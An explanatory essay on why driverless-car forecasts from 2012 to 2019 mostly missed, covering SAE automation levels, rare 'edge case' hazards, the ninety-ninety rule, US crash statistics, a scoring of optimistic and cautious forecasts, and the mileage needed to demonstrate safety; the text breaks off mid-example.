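# Rare driving situations and the missed forecasts for driverless cars, with the question whether general-purpose AI faces the same delay

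## Driverless cars, rare situations and the ninety-ninety rule

A driverless car drives itself on public roads without anyone on board having to watch the traffic or be ready to take the wheel. Between about 2015 and 2022, carmakers, technology companies and engineers gave dates by which such cars would be on sale or carrying passengers, and most of the dates passed without that happening. A common explanation was that the cars learned ordinary driving quickly, but rare situations, such as a mattress on the motorway or a police officer waving traffic through a red light, then took up most of the remaining work. AI forecasters have since argued over whether general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can attempt many kinds of intellectual work, faces the same delay.

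### The driving task

Engineers commonly divide driving software into five stages, which run in a loop many times a second. Suppose a car is coming up behind a delivery van parked on a narrow street. In the sensing stage, the car collects raw measurements from cameras, radar and often lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Recognition software turns the measurements into a list of objects with positions, speeds and labels, in this case a stationary van and a pedestrian standing at its rear doors. Prediction software estimates that over the next few seconds the van will probably stay put but the pedestrian may step into the road. Planning software then picks a path and speed, perhaps slowing down and crossing the centre line to leave a wide gap. Control software converts that plan into steering, braking and acceleration.

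An early mistake carries through to the later stages. If the recognition software classifies the pedestrian as part of the van, the prediction software won't predict the pedestrian's movements, and the planned path will leave no room for the pedestrian. A rare situation can also cause a single stage to fail while the others work. The software may recognise a loose horse correctly but predict its movements poorly.

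The engineering association SAE International sets out the standard vocabulary in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The taxonomy counts steering, controlling speed, watching for and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to other people with lights, horn or gestures as parts of the driving task. Choosing the destination and the time of the trip is not part of the task.

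### Driver assistance and driverless operation

SAE International's 2026 edition of the *Taxonomy and Definitions* sorts automated features into six levels. Level 0 is no automation. At Level 1 the car supports the driver with steering or speed, and at Level 2 with both, but the driver supervises throughout. At Level 3 the car drives itself under defined conditions, and a human must take over after an alert or an obvious malfunction. At Level 4 it drives itself under defined conditions and needs no human to keep the risk down. At Level 5 it also needs no human, and it can drive wherever and whenever a person could.

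For most purposes, the most important distinction is between Levels 2 and 3. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the levels, counts anyone who is expected to stay attentive as still driving, however much the car helps. The level depends on the role the designers gave the human, not on how well the system performs, so a Level 2 system that could handle 999 trips in 1,000 without help would still be Level 2.

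Impressive driver assistance can be far from driverless operation because an attentive driver still handles the rare situations, such as braking for a mattress in the road. Without a driver, the car has to handle all of those situations itself or stop safely. At Level 4, SAE International requires a car that suffers a serious fault or leaves the conditions it was built for to bring itself to a stable stop, for instance by switching on its hazard lights and parking on the shoulder.

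Those conditions make up the *operating domain*, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and hours in which a driverless system is allowed to run. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that drives only inside a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. Another is a truck that carries parts from a sea port to a distribution centre 30 miles away along a fixed route. A small domain excludes many awkward situations, so engineers don't have to solve them. A forecast of "Level 4 by 2020" that doesn't specify a domain is therefore hard to score, since a car on that military base could meet it.

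### Terms for rare situations

An *edge case* is a situation that a driving system rarely encounters and that its engineers may not have prepared it for. Which situations count as edge cases depends on the system. Snow, for example, is an edge case for a car trained in Phoenix but not for one trained in Minneapolis.

The *long tail* is the whole collection of such situations. Each is rare, but there are so many kinds that together they make up a large share of what can go wrong. If 1,000 kinds of situation, such as a ladder in the road or a funeral procession, each turn up once in ten million miles, a car will encounter one of them about every 10,000 miles.

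A *disengagement* happens when, during testing, the automated system hands control to the human driver or the human takes it. For example, a test driver might grab the wheel because the car is steering towards the wrong side of some roadworks. The number of disengagements is an imperfect measure of danger, because a nervous driver takes over more often than a relaxed one.

*Remote assistance* is help from people at a distance who answer a driverless car's queries or suggest a path when its software is uncertain. In an example from SAE International, a car stops for an object in its lane that looks too big to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. The car still does the driving, whereas in remote driving a distant human steers and brakes. The bag is an edge case that the assistant resolves in moments, with no change to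 the software.

A *nine* is a tenfold cut in the failure rate. A car that completes 99 of every 100 left turns across oncoming traffic has two nines at that manoeuvre, and one that completes 999 of every 1,000 has three. The figure means little without its unit, because 99.9 percent per turn, per trip and per mile are very different standards. A car that is 99.9 percent reliable per mile would fail about once every 1,000 miles.

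### The ninety-ninety rule

The idea that the last part of a job takes as long as everything before it is older than driverless cars. In September 1985 Jon Bentley published *Bumper-Sticker Computer Science*, a collection of programmers' maxims, in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*. One of them, which Bentley headed "Rule of Credibility", is now known as the ninety-ninety rule. According to the rule, the first 90 percent of the code takes the first 90 percent of the development time, and the remaining 10 percent "accounts for the other 90 percent of the development time". Bentley credited it to Tom Cargill of Bell Labs, the research laboratory of the telephone company AT&T, but warned that the name beside a maxim was usually just the name of whoever had sent it in.

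The joke is that the two shares of time add up to 180 percent, but the rule describes a real way of getting a forecast wrong. Suppose a team plans a project of 100 weeks and has written 90 percent of the code after 90 weeks. Anybody who extends the trend will predict that the team needs ten more weeks, but by Cargill's rule it needs 90. The team is only halfway through, and each remaining line will take nine times as long to write as each line so far.

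No data supported any of this, and Bentley advised taking all the maxims with a grain of salt. The rule is also about code and development time, not failures or rare situations, so anyone who applies it to driving has to decide what the "90 percent" measures. Waymo, the driverless-car company that began inside Google, did so when it later proposed its own version. Another maxim in the column, from Brian Kernighan of Bell Labs, is closer to the problem with driverless cars: every new user of a new system uncovers a new class of bugs. Replacing "user" with "city" gives a fair description of what happens when an operating domain grows.

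### Share of failures and share of work

People who explain the missed dates by the long tail often conflate two claims. The first is that once a car can handle ordinary traffic, rare situations cause most of the remaining failures. The second is that rare situations account for most of the *residual difficulty*, the work still needed after a system handles the ordinary cases. The second claim does not follow from the first.

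An invented example shows the gap. Suppose a test car fails dangerously 100 times per million miles. Two fairly common situations, say merging into dense traffic and turning left across it, cause five failures each. The other 90 failures come from 900 rare situations, each causing one failure per ten million miles. Call each kind of situation, common or rare, a *hazard type*. The rare hazard types cause 90 percent of the failures, a share that stays fixed in everything that follows.

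Suppose the two common hazard types take 40 weeks of engineering each. The work needed for the 900 rare ones depends on whether they have a common cause. If each needs its own one-week fix, they take 900 weeks. But if they all occur because the recognition software wrongly estimates the distance to any object it cannot label, such as a mattress, a ladder or a horse, then a single 20-week improvement to distance measurement fixes them all. In a mixed case, that improvement fixes 810 of them and the other 90 need separate fixes.

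| How the 900 rare hazard types are related | Weeks on common hazard types | Weeks on rare hazard types | Rare share of failures | Rare share of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shared cause | 80 | 900 | 90% | 92% |
| One shared cause | 80 | 20 | 90% | 20% |
| 810 share a cause, 90 do not | 80 | 110 | 90% | 58% |

The mixed case closely resembles Cargill's rule. After 100 weeks the engineers have dealt with both common hazard types and the shared cause, and the failure rate has dropped from 100 per million miles to nine. Eliminating the last nine takes another 90 weeks. So even after a powerful general improvement, the remaining work can be slow if the standard is strict enough that the remaining failures matter.

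Both pictures have a forerunner in Bentley's column. Craig Zerouni, of a London computer graphics company, advised that a programmer with too many special cases is "doing it wrong", which is a reason to look for a shared cause. Marc Donner of IBM sorted bugs by type and classed only the final 0.8 percent as hard. The rest were syntax errors, trivial logical errors and pointer errors (mistakes about where in memory something sits). The number of failures therefore doesn't determine the effort of removing them, since many failures with a shared cause can take little work to fix and a few hard ones can take a lot.

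The two shares also require different evidence. The share of failures caused by rare situations can be measured from a log of disengagements or crashes, sorted by cause. Measuring the share of work would require knowing how engineers spent their time and whether each fix removed one type of hazard or hundreds.

### How often human drivers crash

Whether nine dangerous failures per million miles is good enough is usually judged by comparison with human drivers, who are safer than their reputation suggests. According to official counts in *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal road safety agency, 39,254 people died on American roads that year, in 3,294 billion miles of driving. That is 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles, or one per 84 million miles. About 1.68 million other crashes injured people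 without killing anyone, roughly 51 per 100 million miles.

Many crashes involve more than one vehicle, so the rate at which human-driven vehicles are in crashes is higher than the rate of crashes. A driverless-car company that reports every crash one of its cars is in should compare its record with the vehicle rate. The National Safety Council (NSC), an American safety organisation, lists NHTSA's counts of vehicles involved beside its counts of crashes. Dividing the miles by each count gives the following.

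| US crashes in 2024 | Number | Miles driven per crash | Miles driven per vehicle involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal | 36,297 | 91 million | 59 million |
| Injury, not fatal | 1,676,700 | 1.96 million | 1.07 million |
| All that police reported | 6,180,241 | 533,000 | 301,000 |

At 12,000 miles a year, the average driver would go about ninety years between injury crashes. Measured per mile, human drivers have six nines of reliability at avoiding injury crashes and between seven and eight at avoiding fatal ones. The invented car above has nine dangerous failures per million miles, while human-driven vehicles are in about 3.3 police-reported crashes over the same distance. The car would compare badly, although some of its failures would presumably end without a collision. A company also needs a very large number of miles to show that its cars have reached rates this low.

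The standard has been getting stricter. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts the 2025 rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, the second lowest on record. NHTSA's November 2026 press release, *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, gives an estimate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026. The fair comparison is with 1.05 for the first half of 2025, because first-half rates tend to be lower than full-year rates.

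These averages are imperfect benchmarks for driverless cars. Police never hear about many minor crashes. NSC estimates that there were 13.1 million crashes of all kinds in 2024, more than twice the official count, and that somebody needed medical attention in 3.4 million of them. A company that logs every scrape will therefore look worse than it should when compared with police figures. The averages also include drunk drivers. NHTSA attributes 30 percent of the 2024 deaths to crashes involving an alcohol-impaired driver, and leaving those deaths out, with the mileage unchanged, lowers the death rate from 1.19 to about 0.83. The rate also varies by state, from 0.47 in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico in NHTSA's estimates for 2025, so a fleet that operates in a single city should be compared with human drivers on that city's streets.

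## Demonstrations and dated forecasts, 1986 to 2018, scored against outcomes

### Early demonstrations

Computers were steering cars on public roads long before anyone promised to sell driverless ones. Carnegie Mellon University started its Navlab series of self-driving vehicles in 1986. In July 1995 two of its researchers, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem, took a modified Pontiac minivan from Pittsburgh to San Diego. RALPH, a program they had developed only a few months earlier, used lane markings, road edges, ruts and the position of the car ahead to locate the centre of the lane in video images, and turned the wheel to follow it. According to Automotive IQ's *Top Five*, RALPH steered for 2,797 of the 2,849 miles, or 98.2 percent. Pomerleau and Jochem recalled in Carnegie Mellon's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015) that they took the wheel when low sun, shadows or fresh asphalt without markings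 disrupted its steering.

The 98.2 percent covers steering only. Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *No Hands Across America!* reports that the researchers worked the throttle and brake themselves. Later the same year, a German car called VaMP controlled both speed and steering over more than 1,600 kilometres and reached 180 kilometres an hour on an open stretch of autobahn, according to Dyna-Vision's *Long distance drive VaMP 1995*. Twenty years later, the parts maker Delphi sent a car 3,400 miles from San Francisco to New York, and it did 99 percent of its own driving. That was less than one percentage point above the earlier American figure, although the later car controlled much more of the driving. The share of miles is a poor measure of progress because it leaves out how hard the miles were that the car did not drive itself.

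Races organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency, brought in the car industry. No vehicle finished the desert course in 2004, but five finished in 2005. Carnegie Mellon won the 2007 Urban Challenge, which required cars to cover about 95 kilometres in traffic without human help. In 1995, the US government was also funding research on a rival idea, roads with magnets and sensors that would guide the cars. After the races, carmakers took up Carnegie Mellon's approach of putting the intelligence in the vehicle. Chris Urmson, who raced for the university and later led Google's driverless-car project, said in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Chris Urmson* that the main lesson was that it could be done at all.

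Google's project began in 2009 with the goals of driving 100,000 miles on public roads, ten times what anyone had managed before, and 1,000 miles of especially interesting routes. According to a talk on VoiceTube, the team finished in about a year and a half and concluded that its technology could work. Chea (2012) reported in *California governor signs driverless cars bill* that the cars had driven more than 300,000 miles by September 2012. That is less than a third of the distance an average American vehicle covers between injury crashes, and Google's cars had people on board ready to take over.

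### Optimistic forecasts and their grounds

The bill that Chea wrote about opened the way for driverless cars in California. At the signing, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said "you can count on one hand" the years until ordinary people could experience the technology. eTeknix's *Robot Cars Will Fill the Roads Within 5 Years Says Google Co-Founder* linked the forecast to the success of Google's road tests.

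In *How a driverless car sees the road*, a talk from March 2015, Urmson said that human drivers make a mistake that leads to an accident about once every 100,000 miles. By Urmson's figures, a self-driving system makes about ten decisions a second, or roughly 1,000 a mile, so to match people it can make no more than one such mistake in 100 million decisions. Urmson also showed rare situations that the cars had handled. In one, a woman in an electric wheelchair was chasing a duck in circles in the road, and the car slowed down and drove on safely. The team was also running three million miles of simulated driving a day.

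At the end of the talk, Urmson said the timing was hard to predict, but that his elder son would be able to get a driving licence in four and a half years and the team was "committed to making sure that doesn't happen". The date came from his son's age. Urmson clearly understood how reliable the cars had to be, but he gave no measurement in the talk of how close they were to one mistake in 100 million decisions.

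Carmakers mostly cited their resources to support their forecasts. When Nissan (2013) promised several "commercially-viable Autonomous Drive vehicles" by 2020, it cited research with leading universities, a proving ground under construction and the record of its chief executive, Carlos Ghosn, who had pledged a mass-market electric car by 2010 and delivered the Leaf. Ford (2016) planned a car without a steering wheel or pedals for 2021. *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021* (Durbin, 2016) reported that the car would start in ride services and be sold to consumers later. Ford cited more than ten years of research, its investments in or partnerships with four start-ups, and a test fleet that was about to grow to 30 cars. These were reasons to think that Ford could build such a car in large numbers once the software worked, but they had little bearing on when it would work.

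In November 2017, General Motors told investors that it planned to launch fleets of robotaxis in several dense cities in 2019, according to Insurance Journal's *GM Plans Fleets of Autonomous Robo-Taxis by 2019* (2017). The Drive's *GM wants to launch a full-scale autonomous ride-sharing service in 2019* quoted GM's president, Dan Ammann, as saying the company would be ready "if we continue on our current rate of change". The ninety-ninety rule is a joke about this kind of extrapolation. Ammann also said that safety would decide when the driver could come out of the car, according to Vanian's *GM Plans to Debut Self-Driving Cars for Ride-Sharing in 2019* (2017).

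In March 2018 Waymo made the largest plan, which was to put up to 20,000 electric Jaguars into its service, enough for a million trips a day. Jaguar Land Rover (2018) said this would happen in the first two years of production, while Waymo's *Meet our newest self-driving vehicle* (2018) said only "in the next few years". Fortune (2018) gave 2020 as the year the cars would join the fleet, and HeraldNet's *Waymo to buy 20,000 Jaguars for robotic ride-hailing service* gave 2020 to 2022 for deliveries, so the end of 2022 is a fair deadline. The plan was ambitious even with perfect software, because a million trips a day from 20,000 cars is 50 trips per car, or one every 29 minutes, day and night.

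Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, gave a new date for driverless cars almost every year. The journalist Victor Luckerson collected several of these dates for *The Ringer*, and Brooks (2019) reprinted the list in *AGI Has Been Delayed* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). The list omits Musk's reasoning, so it is useful for scoring his forecasts but not for judging his arguments.

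### Scoring the optimists

The table scores each forecast twice. On the exact wording, a forecast is met only if what the speaker described existed by the deadline. On the lenient reading, it is met if any company anywhere was carrying the general public without a driver by then, which Waymo began doing in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020. Deadlines are also interpreted generously, so "by 2020" includes all of 2020.

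| Speaker and date | Claim | Deadline | What existed at the deadline | Exact wording | Lenient reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pomerleau, 1995 | Fully autonomous driving is 10 to 20 years away | 2015 | Google's first fully driverless ride on public roads | Missed | Missed |
| Brin, September 2012 | Ordinary people can experience driverless cars within five years | September 2017 | Test cars, but no driverless rides for the public | Missed | Missed |
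| Nissan, August 2013 | Several commercially viable "Autonomous Drive" vehicles | 2020 | Driver assistance for motorways | Unclear | Met |
| Urmson, March 2015 | Urmson's son will not need a driving licence | September 2019 | Waymo trial near Phoenix for approved riders | Missed | Missed |
| Musk, 2015 | "Complete autonomy" for Teslas | 2017 | Driver assistance | Missed | Missed |
| Musk, 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | 2017 | No such drive | Missed | Missed |
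| Ford, August 2016 | A high-volume Level 4 car in a commercial ride service | 2021 | No driverless Ford in service | Missed | Met |
| Musk, 2017 | People can safely sleep in a self-driving Tesla in about two years | 2019 | Driver assistance | Missed | Missed |
| General Motors, November 2017 | Robotaxi fleets in several dense cities | 2019 | No public driverless service | Missed | Missed |
| Waymo, March 2018 | A driverless ride service in Phoenix | 2018 | A few hundred approved riders, with safety drivers on board | Missed | Missed |
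| Jaguar Land Rover and Waymo, March 2018 | Up to 20,000 driverless Jaguars and a million trips a day | 2022 | A far smaller fleet (about 1,500 cars even in May 2025) | Missed | Met |
| Urmson, March 2018 | Tens of thousands of driverless vehicles | 2021 | No fleet near that size | Missed | Met |
| Musk, April 2019 | A million Teslas that nobody needs to watch over | 2020 | Driver assistance | Missed | Met |

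As worded, 12 of the 13 forecasts did not come true, and Nissan's is too vague to score. A year after the forecast, Nissan's *Carlos Ghosn outlines launch timetable for autonomous drive technologies* (2014) explained that drivers would stay in control and "at the wheel". The Christian Science Monitor's *Nissan's driverless car* concluded that the 2020 car would not be fully autonomous. By that definition, Nissan delivered part of its plan. It sold cars that could keep their lane on a motorway, but not the promised cars that could cross city junctions without the driver's intervention.

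Read strictly, a few of the other forecasts might not count as misses. "Up to 20,000" cars is compatible with any smaller number, Ammann's forecast was conditional, and Urmson described his son's licence as a goal, which Fortune (2015) reported again that October with a four-year horizon. Pomerleau's forecast might also count as correct if a single ride is enough, because Dolgov (2017), in a talk about Waymo, dated the world's first fully driverless ride on public roads to 2015. But most people would not take one ride to mean that autonomous driving had arrived.

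The lenient reading changes the verdicts on Nissan, Ford, the Jaguar plan, Urmson's 2018 forecast and Musk's 2019 forecast. All five had deadlines after October 2020, and the eight forecasts that still miss had earlier ones. The lenient score therefore depends only on the deadline, and it counts Musk's forecast of a million Teslas as correct because Waymo ran a few minivans in Arizona. It measures how well people predicted the first service by anyone, a much weaker claim than most of them made.

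Judged that way, some of the forecasts were fairly close. Brin allowed five years, and the first public service took eight. Urmson allowed four and a half in 2015, and the service took a little over five and a half. General Motors' deadline passed about ten months before Waymo opened its service. Forecasts of scale were much less accurate. According to Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Waymo had about 1,500 Jaguars on the road in May 2025. That was one-thirteenth of the planned fleet, more than two years after the deadline.

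Sources conflict on whether any company had removed the human safety driver by the earlier deadlines. In his 2019 essay, Brooks wrote that no trial on public roads had done so, and that Waymo's Phoenix trial was open to only 400 approved people. But Fox Business' *Waymo Takes Another Step Towards World Domination* reported that in the spring of 2018 Jaguar had described Waymo as the only company running cars on public roads with nobody in the front seat. Brooks's statement was probably too broad. The scores don't depend on whether he was right, because the public could not hail an empty car in either year.

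### How fast the dates moved

A series of missed dates is more informative than a single one because it shows whether the forecaster was getting closer. Three of Musk's forecasts describe roughly the same product, a Tesla that needs no one's attention. He expected it in 2017 when asked in 2015, in 2019 when asked in 2017, and in 2020 when asked in 2019. A straight line fitted to these points has a slope of 0.75, meaning the promised date slipped by about nine months per calendar year. The slope would be 0 if he had never changed the date and 1 if he had always said "two years from now". Adding his 2016 forecast of a coast-to-coast drive raises the slope to 0.83.

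With a slope of 0.75, the remaining wait shrinks by three months a year and reaches zero during 2023. With a slope of 0.83, it reaches zero in mid-2025. Someone who had corrected for Musk's record in this way would still have been too optimistic. According to Brooks, Tesla's taxi service in Austin still had human safety monitors on board for paying customers in December 2025. In October Musk had promised 500 cars in Austin by the end of the year, but by November he was promising to double a fleet of about 30. The slope is only a rough estimate because it rests on so few points, rounded to whole years. If Musk had said 2021 instead of 2020 in the last forecast, the slope would be exactly 1.

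Urmson's date for large fleets slipped faster, over a shorter period. By then he ran his own driverless-vehicle company, Aurora. A reader's comment under Brooks's 2019 essay quotes Urmson as saying in March 2018 that Aurora's partners wanted to launch in 2020 or 2021 with tens of thousands of vehicles. In March 2019 Urmson expected tens of thousands over the next five years, or by 2024. The date had slipped by at least three years in a single year. The first date was what the partners wanted, so some of the slip may be the difference between a sales target and an engineer's own estimate.

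### Scoring the cautious forecasters

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and founder of several robot companies, published dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has scored them every year since. His stated motive, in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (Brooks, 2022), was the amount of hype about self-driving cars, AI and space travel. Most of the driving predictions say an event will happen "no earlier than" a given year. The table applies the same two readings to these and other cautious forecasts. Under the lenient reading, a service counts even if it uses remote assistance or has a small operating domain.

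| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Exact wording | Lenient reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most car executives, 2015 | A commercial autonomous car is a decade or more away | Right, if it means a car on sale | Five years too pessimistic |
| Pomerleau, 2015 | Commercially available autonomous vehicles are five or ten years away | Unclear | Right |
| Brooks, January 2018 | Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed stops and limited hours, no earlier than 2021 | Right | Three months too pessimistic |
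| Brooks, January 2018 | Such services in ten major US cities, no earlier than 2025 | Right | Right |
| Brooks, January 2018 | Such services in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities, no earlier than 2028 | Open until the end of 2027 | Open until the end of 2027 |
| Brooks, January 2018 | Driverless taxis in a major US city that stop wherever riders choose, no earlier than 2032 | Disputed | About eight years too pessimistic |
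| Jensen Huang, January 2018 | A car that is driverless everywhere, in all conditions, is five to ten years away | Right so far | Does not apply |
| Brooks, May 2019 | No driverless Tesla taxis open to the public at the end of 2020 | Right | Right |
| Urmson, April 2019 | Small-scale deployments within five years | Right | Right |

Brooks predicted that a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points would arrive no earlier than 2032. In the scorecard of January 2025, Brooks wrote that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", but did not count the prediction as a miss, for two reasons. People at a distance help the cars when they get stuck, and a Waymo picks its own stopping place, which is often not the rider's door. The second reason is a fair reading of the prediction's original words. The first is weaker, because Brooks argues that cars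 with such help fall short of Level 4, but under SAE International's definitions a car that gets advice from a remote assistant is still doing the driving. Most riders would say that the service arrived in 2024, eight years before the earliest date Brooks gave.

*House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) relaxes the earlier definition and counts services with remote help towards the 50 cities. Brooks nevertheless declared that prediction correct about 18 months early, reasoning that Waymo had five cities in 2025, planned to reach ten in 2026, and would need a fivefold increase in 2027. He is probably right about that prediction. But if remote help counts there, it should also count for the 2021 and 2032 predictions, and both then fail, the 2021 prediction by a few months and only if the Phoenix suburbs qualify as a major city.

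The form of the predictions also helps Brooks's score. A "no earlier than" forecast fails only if the event comes early. Brooks predicted that a freeway lane reserved for driverless cars would come no earlier than 2021. There is still no such lane, so the prediction counts as correct, although it didn't indicate that the wait would be this long. A forecaster who wrote "no earlier than 2100" for every item would have a nearly perfect record by now. Brooks does acknowledge that the predictions were on the whole a little too optimistic. One prediction also has a latest date, that a major city would ban human-driven cars from a sizeable area by 2031, and Brooks thinks it is in grave danger of failing.

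*‘These Computers Can’t Fail.’ Why Autonomous Cars Are So Challenging* (Nusca, 2018) reports that Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, thought a car that drives everywhere was five to ten years away but expected earlier successes on set motorway routes or in limited areas. Most of the optimists did not make this distinction. Huang's reason was that a driving computer has to detect its own failure and keep operating, whereas his laptop still froze. The lower end of his range has held up, as no car could drive everywhere in January 2023. The upper end falls in January 2028.

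Urmson later predicted small deployments within five years and then a gradual spread "over the next 30 to 50 years". Journalists have often quoted the 30 to 50 years as a retreat from the optimism of 2015, and Brooks took it to mean that a car able to drive anywhere was that far off. The fuller quotation, which appears in the comments under the essay, supports a milder reading. The forecast of small deployments came true in 2020, about 18 months after Urmson made it. The forecast of a gradual spread is about how long it takes to replace the cars on the road, and nobody can score it before 2049.

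The cautious side's best argument was about rare situations. A reader offered Brooks a ride in a Tesla on the Massachusetts Turnpike at 75 miles per hour, to show how far the technology had come. Brooks replied that he had been following it since 1987, when the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns announced self-driving at 90 kilometres an hour on an autobahn. But "average case performance does not include edge case performance", Brooks said, and edge cases were delaying deployment. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of machine learning, had made a similar case in 2016 and repeated it in *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven’t Earned Their Stripes*. Marcus argued that systems that learn from examples do well when the road resembles their training data, but that they have few examples of uncommon situations such as a parade, where a person who has rarely seen one can still work out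 that it is best to stop and wait.

Marcus gave no date, so there is nothing to score. He later conceded that snow and rain were less of a problem than in 2016, which suggests that more data and engineering reduced some weaknesses, even if they did not solve edge cases in general. His argument implies that progress will slow after the easy part, but not how long the slow part will last, so a forecaster who fully accepted it could have predicted either 2021 or 2050.

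How a forecast scores also depends on when it is scored. In January 2024, the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* treated sceptics as vindicated because authorities had ordered robotaxis off the streets. Those robotaxis belonged to Cruise, which General Motors owned. Waymo kept operating, and a year later Brooks was explaining why its San Francisco service did not quite refute the 2032 prediction.

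### Selection bias in lists of forecasts

The optimists' table cannot show how often experts were wrong about driverless cars, because it contains the forecasts people remembered, and those are mostly bold ones that failed. Brooks's scorecard includes a chart of 20 forecasts by major executives. Of these, 18 were due by the end of 2025, and Brooks counts none of them as met, even late. But Brooks has republished the chart for years as an illustration of hype, and an unremarkable forecast would not have been chosen for it.

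Many forecasts were cautious. Fortune's 2015 article on Google reported that most car executives expected a commercial autonomous car to take a decade or more, but it did not name them and focused on Urmson's forecast of four years. If a list of forecasts had included each of those executives separately, the typical 2015 forecast would look cautious, and too cautious under the lenient reading.

The 13 forecasts are also far from independent. Most come from two sources, with four from Musk and four from Google's project or its successor, Waymo. Executives may have copied each other's dates or felt pressure to match them, and companies had commercial reasons to announce early ones. Some of the wording is second-hand. Musk's claims come from Luckerson's summary, and Pomerleau was recalling in 2015 what he and his colleagues had said twenty years before. A better estimate of the error rate would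 need a sample chosen before anyone knew the outcomes, such as every answer to a survey of engineers in 2015, with the definition of "driverless" fixed in advance.

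## The arithmetic of rare hazards

### What a drive without failures proves

Many of the forecasts of the 2010s followed drives in which a car made no serious mistakes. A drive like that is stronger evidence of safety the longer it is. Suppose a car has the same small chance, r, of failing in each mile, regardless of what happened in earlier miles. Its chance of getting through one mile without failing is 1 − r, and its chance of getting through n miles is (1 − r)^n. When r is small, that is very close to e^(−rn), where e is about 2.718.

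If a car fails at an average rate of r per mile, its chance of driving n miles without a failure is e^(−rn). When a car completes such a drive, the usual 95 percent standard rules out any failure rate that would have made this chance less than 5 percent. The chance is exactly 5 percent when rn equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is about 3, so the drive rules out failure rates above about 3/n per mile.

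For a 10-mile demonstration, the limit is roughly 0.3 failures per mile. The exact figure is 0.26, because the approximation is less accurate at rates this high. A car that fails about every four miles would complete one in twenty of these demonstrations without a failure, so a company that filmed twenty attempts could expect one good video. The average American vehicle goes 301,000 miles between police-reported crashes. To show that its car does at least as well, a company would need to drive about 900,000 miles without a crash.

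### The distance needed to match human drivers

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, applied this method to road deaths. They started from the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

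Kalra and Paddock made the same calculation for injuries and crashes, and for two harder tasks.

| What the driving has to show, with 95 percent confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car's rate is no higher than this, if it has no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| The car's rate to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
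| The car's rate is 20 percent lower than the human rate | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

A company could therefore show with fairly little driving that its cars rarely crash, but showing that they rarely kill anyone would take much more. The 275 million miles is also a minimum, because it applies only if the cars cause no deaths during the test. A single death would raise the distance to about 435 million miles. Cars that were 20 percent safer than human drivers would cause an average of 2.4 deaths in 275 million miles, and would have about a one in eleven chance of causing none.

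A test of 11 billion miles has an 80 percent chance of detecting that a car is safer than human drivers if it is 20 percent safer. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the safer car about 99. Chance alone typically moves a count of 99 up or down by about 10 (its square root), so the gap of 25 is two and a half times the usual random variation. If the car were only 5 percent safer, the gap would be smaller relative to that variation, and the same chance of detecting it would require 215 billion miles.

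*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), an engineering paper, criticised RAND's calculation and similar ones from Volvo and the driver-assistance company Mobileye for using a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate when crashes are few. The inaccuracy hardly affects RAND's figure of 11 billion miles, which is based on about 99 deaths, but it matters for a much safer car. If a car killed people 90 percent less often than human drivers do, Kalra and Paddock's formula would give only 70 million miles. Human drivers would cause less than one death on average over that distance, so even a record with no deaths would be weak evidence that the car was safer. An exact calculation gives about 435 million miles, which is still a long way but far less than 11 billion.

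These calculations also assume that the car does not change during the test. Philip Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, pointed out that every software update, perhaps every week, could invalidate the miles driven before it. Taken strictly, this means a company would have to drive all 275 million miles between two updates, which with weekly updates would take about 65,000 cars driving day and night. Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, also warned that the human benchmark is uncertain and that companies have an incentive to pick a flattering one, for instance by counting only crashes that were mostly their own car's fault.

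Another contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* thought that nobody would build a driverless car without taking many precautions, so it was more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence engineers already had. This is a fair objection to treating 275 million miles as a requirement. But the same contributor defended calculations under ideal conditions, because they can show that a claim of great safety rests on far too little evidence.

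### Two cars with the same failure rate

Test drives also let engineers find and fix problems. How quickly this makes a car safer depends on how its failures are divided among hazard types.

Suppose two cars each fail once per 1,000 miles on average. The first faces 10 types of hazard, each of which causes a failure once every 10,000 miles. The second faces 100,000 types, each of which causes a failure once every 100 million miles. Suppose also that engineers fix each type as soon as it causes a failure.

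After 100,000 miles, the chance that any particular hazard type in the first car has not yet appeared is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. The engineers have almost certainly fixed all ten types by then, but there is about a 1 in 2,200 chance that one remains and still causes a failure every 10,000 miles. Averaged over both possibilities, the first car's failure rate is about 5 per 100 million miles.

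Over the same distance, the second car fails about 100 times. The engineers fix 100 hazard types, ten times as many as they fixed in the first car, but 99,900 remain. The second car now fails once every 1,001 miles.

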